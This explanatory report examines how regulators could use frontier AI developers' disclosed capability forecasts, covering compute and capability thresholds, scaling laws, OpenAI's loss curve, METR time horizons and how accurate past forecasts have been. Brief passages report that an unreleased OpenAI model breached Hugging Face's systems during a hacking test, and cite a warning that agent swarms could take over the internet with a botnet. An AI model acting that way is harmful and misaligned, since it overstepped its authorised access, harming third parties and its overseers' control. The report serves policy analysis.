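# How regulators can use AI developers' own capability forecasts, disclosed with a public explanation

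## Capability thresholds, developers' forecasts and what the regulator cannot see

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which extra duties, safeguards or limits begin to apply. A company might promise to hold back any model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon until protections against that use are in place. Several AI companies have made such promises since 2023, and governments have started to ask for them. Whoever sets a threshold wants to know when a model will reach it, and the model's developers have the best evidence.

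Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A regulator could ask them to disclose what they expect their next models to be able to do, with a public explanation of the evidence, method and uncertainty behind each estimate. It could then use the estimates to decide where to set thresholds and how early to act. Some parts of this arrangement already exist, and others are only proposals.

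### Thresholds on computation and thresholds on ability

The best-known AI thresholds in law are compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation in a model's training as a stand-in for its capability. This is counted in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, it would take about 53,000 chips running for a week to reach the European threshold, and ten times as many to reach the Californian one.

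Computation has a great practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses the term "determination time" for the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable. Training computation has an early determination time, while test results come only after development and effects on the public only after release. Heim and Koessler point out that outsiders such as cloud providers can also verify how much computation a developer used without learning its trade secrets.

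Computation, however, tracks ability only loosely. Training methods improve, so the same 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Developers have also shifted computation from training to answering questions, which a count of training operations misses. Both groups of researchers therefore want compute thresholds to serve as an inexpensive first filter for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

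In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, should be the main trigger for additional safety measures. In principle they would rather set limits on risk itself, the likelihood and severity of harm, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main trigger.

AI companies have so far written most of the capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR, found thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. OpenAI, for example, has a High level for cyberattacks and a higher one called Critical. A model reaches High if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about), or if it gives meaningful help with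 complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before the company deploys it, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

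Developers have recently suggested taking the idea further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to a commentary of the same title by Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, one of its two principles is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Such a condition binds nobody until someone has specified the next threshold and the safeguards required, and both are hard to specify without some idea of what the next models will be able to do.

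### Why a test result comes too late

A model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists. Many other products can be tested after they are made but before they can do harm. Bommasani and colleagues mention the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check on a finished toy before any child touches it. An AI model, however, can do damage before it goes on sale, because the developer's own staff use it first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced on 7 April. Staff may also use versions that lack the public product's safety filters.

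In 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to the model.

Safeguards therefore have to be ready before the test result arrives. How long before depends on the lead time, the time a regulator or developer needs to put a safeguard or rule in place. OpenAI's experience with another of its models, Astra, gives a rough idea of the lead time for a developer in a hurry. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in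 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The Hugging Face breach was also a reason for that pause. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. New monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity being monitored.

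OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. The company released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The release came just under four weeks after the first warning, going by the company's own account of both the ability and the safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for protection during the development of a Critical model, but the company learned that it might have one only by testing a model that already existed, and it had to stop work to catch up. It also had a head start, having published the first version of its framework in December 2023. A regulator would probably need much longer, because it has to draft a rule, consult on it and find people who can run the tests. If the threat is to power stations or hospitals,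 their operators need time as well.

### Measurements, forecasts and plans

A developer can tell a regulator three different sorts of thing about its models, and company announcements tend to run them together.

A measurement is the result of testing an existing model. A capability forecast is a dated estimate of what a future model will be able to do, best given as a probability. A plan is a developer's statement of how much it intends to train, and when.

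OpenAI's December 2025 warning about cyberattacks included a measurement and something like a forecast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the measurement as two scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then wrote that it expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" and that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

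OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so the warning was right about the direction. But it was a weak forecast because it gave no probability or date. Nobody could have marked it wrong if the first High model had arrived in 2028. "Planning as though" also describes precautions, and a sensible company takes precautions even against events it thinks quite unlikely. A regulator could not tell from the warning whether OpenAI put the chance that its next model would be High at 15% or 85%.

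The August 2026 statement about Astra expressed doubt about how to interpret a measurement of an existing model that the company was testing. It is also easy to mistake for a forecast, because "cannot rule out" sounds like a prediction.

Plans are different again because the developer controls them. On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold; ten days later it restarted a large run that it had paused. A change like that shifts any forecast with a date in it. The chance that a developer's next model crosses some threshold within a year depends partly on how capable the model is and partly on whether the company trains it in time. If a developer halves its estimate, it would be useful for a regulator to know whether the developer has learned something about the technology or just postponed a training run.

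The three also differ in how an outsider can check them. An outside tester with access to the model can repeat a measurement. An inspector can compare a plan with the developer's chips and how they are being used. A forecast cannot be tested when it is made, so the regulator can either wait for the outcome or examine the evidence and reasoning behind it. A public explanation therefore matters more for a forecast than for a test score.

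### What only the developer knows

Why not have the regulator make its own forecast? It can, and it probably should, but it would be working with much less. Four things in particular sit inside the company:

- Training results. While a run is under way the developer can see how quickly the model is improving, often well before anyone outside knows that the run exists.
- Unreleased models. At the beginning of August 2026 an outsider could study GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed at High. OpenAI had Astra, which it would assess at Critical within a month.
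- Research findings. A better training method raises what the next model can do with the same computation, and a company has obvious commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.
- Schedules: when the next run starts, how large it is, when staff get to use the result, and whether the company is thinking of holding it back.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why regulators know less about models used only inside a company than about products on the market. Users complain about a marketed product, researchers and journalists examine it, and competitors study it, so a regulator learns a fair amount even if the company says nothing. A model used only internally gets none of this outside scrutiny, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them.

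A regulator can also face a circular problem. It may have the power to demand documents about any model above a certain level, but need those documents to find out that such a model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with older industries. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies have to submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. AI companies do have some duties to disclose. California and New York, for example, require quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, but the regulator doesn't get the underlying test data.

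Developers get surprised by their own models, so they should not be assumed to be hiding an answer they already know. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra rested on a few days of new tests, and the company published it the day after reaching it. But developers do have better evidence than regulators, and have it earlier. A regulator that wants to act with enough lead time needs that evidence or the judgements the company has formed from it.

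### A case: 30% in private, 10% in public

Suppose a regulator has set a cyberattack threshold much like OpenAI's Critical level. A model crosses it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding it. A frontier developer is preparing its next model. Its staff, who have seen the early training results and know the schedule, put the chance that the model crosses the threshold within 12 months at 30%. The company uses this internal forecast for its own planning but discloses 10% to the regulator and the public.

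The difference between a 30% and a 10% chance of crossing the threshold could easily determine whether safeguards are ready in time. Suppose the regulator needs six months to put them in place and starts once the chance exceeds 20%. It would start now if the forecast were 30%, but wait if it were 10%. If the model then crosses the threshold in month eight, a regulator that started immediately will have been ready for two months, while one that waited until the crossing will not be ready until month fourteen.

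The 10% figure does not look suspicious from outside. On either figure, the model will most likely not cross the threshold within the year, so nobody will have a reason to look back at the forecast. If it does cross, the company can fairly say that things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The difference between the figures might have an innocent explanation, such as a disagreement between the forecasting team and the executives who signed the disclosure, or the company might have disclosed the lower number to avoid stricter rules.

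The case raises four questions. Is the forecast any good? The staff's 30% could be badly off, so a regulator that managed to obtain this honest estimate might still have a wrong number. Is the disclosed forecast sincere, meaning that it matches what the company believes and plans around? Can anyone outside the company check it, before the 12 months are up or even afterwards? And what should the regulator do with a disclosed figure of 10% when it knows that the company's real forecast might be 30%?

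## How developers forecast what a model will be able to do

The quality of the 30% forecast in the example depends on how the developer's staff made it. One well-established method starts with how well small models predict text, a task far removed from cyberattacks. The forecaster uses those results to predict how well a large model will do at the same task, converts that prediction into expected scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and then judges what the scores would mean outside the tests. The first step is close to ordinary curve fitting, but the last involves a lot of guesswork.

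### From small training runs to loss

A language model's first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Developers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

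Loss falls as training computation grows, and a scaling law describes how:

L = E + a · C^(−b)

- L is the predicted loss.
- C is the amount of training computation.
- E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of computation removes that part.
- a is the size of the remaining, reducible part when C equals 1, in whatever unit the developer has chosen.
- b sets how quickly the reducible part shrinks. If b is 0.1, ten times the computation removes about a fifth of it.

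The developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of E, a and b that best fit their results, and then puts in the value of C for the large run it is planning.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from a longer formula, L = E + A/p^i + B/d^k, where p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), d is the amount of training data, and E, A, B, i and k are constants to fit. Computation is proportional to p times d. If a developer always splits its computation between parameters and data in the best way, the last two terms merge into the single term above, with b = ik/(i + k).

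The researchers fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, small by current standards, and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. The result depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before a run, such as how large a correction the model makes at each step. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. Two companies could therefore train the same small models and get quite different forecasts because one tried more combinations of settings.

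Even fits that match the data well give different predictions far from it. When Lourie and colleagues compared laws from independent samples of runs, the laws agreed closely at the sizes they had trained, but the estimates of E varied wildly. As an invented example, suppose a developer's small runs range from C = 1 to C = 100. One fit has E = 0.50, a = 1.00 and b = 0.100, and another has E = 0.60, a = 0.90 and b = 0.115. The two agree to within 0.004 everywhere in that range. For a run at C = 1,000,000, the first predicts a loss of 0.75 and the second 0.78. On OpenAI's recent figures, that small gap can amount to anything from a couple of months to a year and a half.

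### From loss to benchmark scores

The forecaster next has to convert the predicted loss into a measure closer to ability, because nobody defines a capability threshold by how well a model predicts text. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the traditional method is a second fit, in which the forecaster plots existing models' benchmark scores against their losses, draws a curve through the points, and reads off the score at the predicted loss.

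Performance on many tests does not improve predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to show a clear trend, or stayed near chance and then rose sharply. The data came from existing academic projects, and better methods may raise the 39%, but the current figure is a poor basis for forecasting performance on a task that nobody has checked.

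The choice of text for measuring loss matters too. The same study compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models appeared to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

Forecasting looks more promising for a developer that changes little between models. Models trained on the same data have about equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size and design. The 2026 paper on small models relies on this finding and confirms it on several tests. The finding doesn't hold when the training data changes, and a developer that wants a better model has a good reason to change the data. Raschka gives adjusting the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the "fairly boring work" that may still produce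 gains.

Forecasters can do somewhat better by using more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to averaging, since a single loss figure hides which tokens the model has learned to predict. The paper trained a neural network on public models' accuracy at earlier points in training and their loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions of accuracy had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. But a low average error is less reassuring if the few abilities that improve suddenly are the dangerous ones.

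One reason an ability can jump while loss falls smoothly is that many tasks need a long run of successes. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. A developer that counted only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time, then find that the model had become a capable attacker. Counting successful steps would give it more warning. Lourie and colleagues note in their study of the 46 tasks that a different measure can sometimes smooth out a jump like this, but that some tasks stay abrupt. For those tasks, results from before the jump are little help in predicting what happens after it.

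### From benchmark scores to real tasks

OpenAI's capture-the-flag results show why the last step is difficult. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored well, yet OpenAI did not treat it as having High capability in cybersecurity. Breaking into a practice system is evidence about whether a model could break into a well-defended company, but someone has to judge how strong that evidence is.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best out of a model with better tools, instructions and surrounding software. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast AI agents' scores on tests of software development, hacking and machine-learning research. They tried six methods on the past results of 38 models, then used release date to predict a rating based on human preferences, and that rating to predict the benchmark score.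 For the beginning of 2026, they predicted 54% on the software test for general agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. A threshold based on what an attacker could do with the model should use something like the higher figure, because attackers have time to build good tools. The researchers warned that even this figure might be too low, since they had not allowed for recent gains from giving models more computation while they answer.

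The staff could have reached their 30% by multiplying three estimates. Suppose they give the next run an 80% chance of reaching their target loss within 12 months. If it does, they think there is a 60% chance that the model reaches a certain hacking score, and if it reaches that score, a 60% chance that it can hack real, well-defended systems. The product is 29%, leaving aside any other route to the threshold. If each estimate is ten points too high, the forecast should have been about 18%; if each is ten points too low, it should have been about 44%. The regulator in the example starts work at 20%, so ordinary errors could put an honest forecast on the wrong side of 20%.

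### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify disclosure. He wants developers to use log-perplexity to compare their models and to inform common safety standards.

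GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance, and the mathematics model gave it 47%. A model at 0.68 to 0.70 would give it about 50%.

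Only the last of these is a forecast, and "further transformative capabilities" could cover almost anything. OpenAI observed the link between 0.76 and mathematics once it had the model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The second step is again the weak one, because OpenAI may have a good idea of when it will reach 0.70 but a much poorer idea of what the model will be able to do then.

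Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR. OpenAI had measured all 13 models in the series on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

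This greatly changes any forecast date. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 0.06 ÷ 0.022, or about 2.7 years, at the old rate, but 0.06 ÷ 0.156, or 0.38 years (under five months), at the new one. The count starts when OpenAI first had the 0.76 model, which was before the release date METR plotted, so some of that time had already passed when the post came out.

The new rate is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts it at about four to ten times the old rate, depending on how METR fits the trend. The table shows how this affects the waiting time. Its second row uses the average fall from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, which came roughly four years later.

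| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Months from 0.76 to 0.70 | Months from 0.76 to 0.68 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend | 0.022 | 33 | 44 |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.058 | 13 | 17 |
| Four times the old trend | 0.088 | 8 | 11 |
| METR's main fit | 0.156 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten times the old trend | 0.22 | 3 | 4 |

Which row is the better forecast depends on why the curve bent. With fixed constants and steadily growing computation, the scaling law implies that loss should fall a little less each year, so something unusual must have happened. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The curve fits this explanation. Mowshowitz reads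 it as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. If gw is right, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has caught up, and the second row is probably a better guide than the fourth. But Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, in which case even the fourth row could be too slow.

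More data would help settle this, as Cotra and Denain say. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead of dates. That would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI using more chips and how much came from better methods, so a forecaster could treat the two separately.

The measurements are also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code and OpenAI measured loss on code. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though he notes that OpenAI acknowledges the sample is small. He also raises the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, as a possible problem. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that. A model that cuts text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions, which raises its average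 loss without making the model worse.

### Progress that loss does not show

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster using only the loss curve would have expected no improvement.

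Techkoll reports a break in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 but no matching break in two measures of general capability, METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. They offered this only as a possible explanation, and the note had less review than METR's full reports.

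*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their curves can't be compared directly.

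Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a forecaster misses by looking at loss alone. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. The estimate was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or a miscellaneous mix, which is mild evidence against Ord's worry. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, it matters for proposals to make perplexity a regulatory limit, and a developer that forecasts from loss needs a second forecast for everything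 it does after pretraining.

### Extrapolating a capability index

A forecaster can also extend a trend in measured ability directly, without using loss. This method automatically includes gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning, and outsiders can use it with public results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single capability scale and finds that the best ones had improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate would add about 1.65 units, or three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This forecast is hard to use on its own because the scale doesn't show whether the future model could plan a cyberattack. The forecaster still has to estimate which real tasks a model with that score could do.

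The growth rate of an index can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the pace changed in April 2024. Epoch AI's researchers link the speed-up to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible curves by how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it, which is a sensible way to choose a curve for forecasting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

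An industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread that began that year, separates the ECI frontier by developer. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps as it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. A forecaster who saw two successive doublings in the whole industry's pace would therefore expect far too much progress. A regulator that receives a forecast from one developer would do better to compare it with that developer's own past models than with the industry trend.

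Whether a company has crossed a threshold can depend on how the trend is read. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automating research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on a METR investigation of the company. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But both conclusions look much weaker if nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up.

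### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Task length is easier to interpret than an index. METR's 50% time horizon is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a full working week, takes 5.3 doublings, or a little over three years. Epoch AI found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. A 40% speed-up would cut the doubling time from seven months to five, and the wait to about two years and three months.

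However, the same proportional increase in task length can be harder for models when the tasks are longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the pace of progress on tasks under 30 minutes would predict success on longer tasks too early.

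*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the smooth trend results almost automatically from the method. METR assumes that success rates decline along a fixed S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and it mostly adds models it expects to advance the state of the art. Meanwhile, developers are trying to improve their models on these kinds of tasks. As a result, a new model that solves one more task will nearly always fall close to the trend line.

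Measurement is also getting harder, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports for the abilities that matter most to AI research. Part of the difficulty is in estimating how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for people who failed at a task and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is seven months, a developer could have the trend exactly right and still, because of an error that large, be wrong by more than eight months about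 when its model will reach a given task length.

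## How accurate past forecasts of AI capabilities have been

An estimate like the 30% in the example depends heavily on judgement, so a regulator would want to know how accurate such estimates have been. Developers have published few forecasts that anyone can score, and almost none with a probability. Outsiders' forecasts are easier to score because hundreds of people have answered the same precisely worded questions. Both groups have underestimated AI capabilities more often than they have overestimated them.

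### What developers predicted

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. It said that it could be wrong but that its research progress supported the forecast, which therefore drew on inside information.

The significant discoveries came ten months later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It was one of six problems still open from a list of seven, each with a million-dollar prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI had it checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. In October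 the company released more results, 372 papers by the count in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several checking programs by the next day.

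Anyone who planned around OpenAI's forecast would have expected about 26 months before AI could make significant discoveries, but it took only ten. Read literally, the forecast still holds, because a system that can solve Navier–Stokes can also make very small discoveries, and there will presumably be systems in 2028 that make significant ones. The forecast gave only a minimum for what AI would be able to do, so faster progress can't make it wrong, but regulators mostly need to know how soon significant discoveries could arrive.

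OpenAI's staff were surprised by what their own model did. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set the model on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher there. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it tried because of rumours that someone had solved two of the problems and because of a "step change" in the model's performance. The agents had their answer to Navier–Stokes on 5 September. Brown's remark is compatible with a 10% or 20% chance of success, and OpenAI presumably wouldn't have tried if it had thought the chance negligible. Still, the forecast covered only four days, and the people making it could test the model as much as they liked.

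OpenAI did better with its autumn 2025 target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had reached it. By the post's definition, an intern can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but a stricter assessor might have decided that OpenAI missed the target.

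The target was also closer to a plan than to a forecast. OpenAI decided how much effort to put into the intern, wrote the definition and judged the result. It counts as a hit, but it is weak evidence of how well the company predicts things it doesn't control. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's best-known forecast is still open. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. After the Riemann proof, AI arguably has that level of ability in mathematics, but nobody has yet shown that it does in most disciplines.

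The company's chief executive seems to have pushed back his date for powerful AI and then become more worried again. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer", that is, until mid-2027 to mid-2028. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This warning will be hard to score in September 2027, because "could" doesn't specify a probability and nobody will deliberately test whether agents can take over the internet.

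These public statements are weak evidence about companies' internal forecasts, which are rarely published. A company's apparent beliefs can also depend on who is speaking. The Decoder reports that Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, predicted that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering. His prediction was much bolder than "very small discoveries", and it came after OpenAI executives had deleted posts that wrongly credited GPT-5 with solving open mathematics problems. Outsiders can't tell which statement was closer to what the research staff thought. OpenAI's incorrect forecast about discoveries and its correct one about the intern therefore don't prove whether its internal forecasts were good or bad.

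### What experts and skilled forecasters predicted

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects and "superforecasters", people with a history of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

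The forecasters were much too cautious about AI. Experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results AI achieved on benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension, while superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about progress in general.

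Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat the trend line. A developer's forecast ought to beat the trend line before a regulator gives it much weight.

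Forecasters did better a few years later, when predicting over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 volunteers, mostly early in AI careers, who predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, they predicted a score of 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were somewhat too high for software engineering (88% against 80.9%) and too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%).

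The forecasters were least accurate on hacking. They predicted a score of 62% on Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag tasks, but the result was 82%. Some had not extended the existing trend, and some had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

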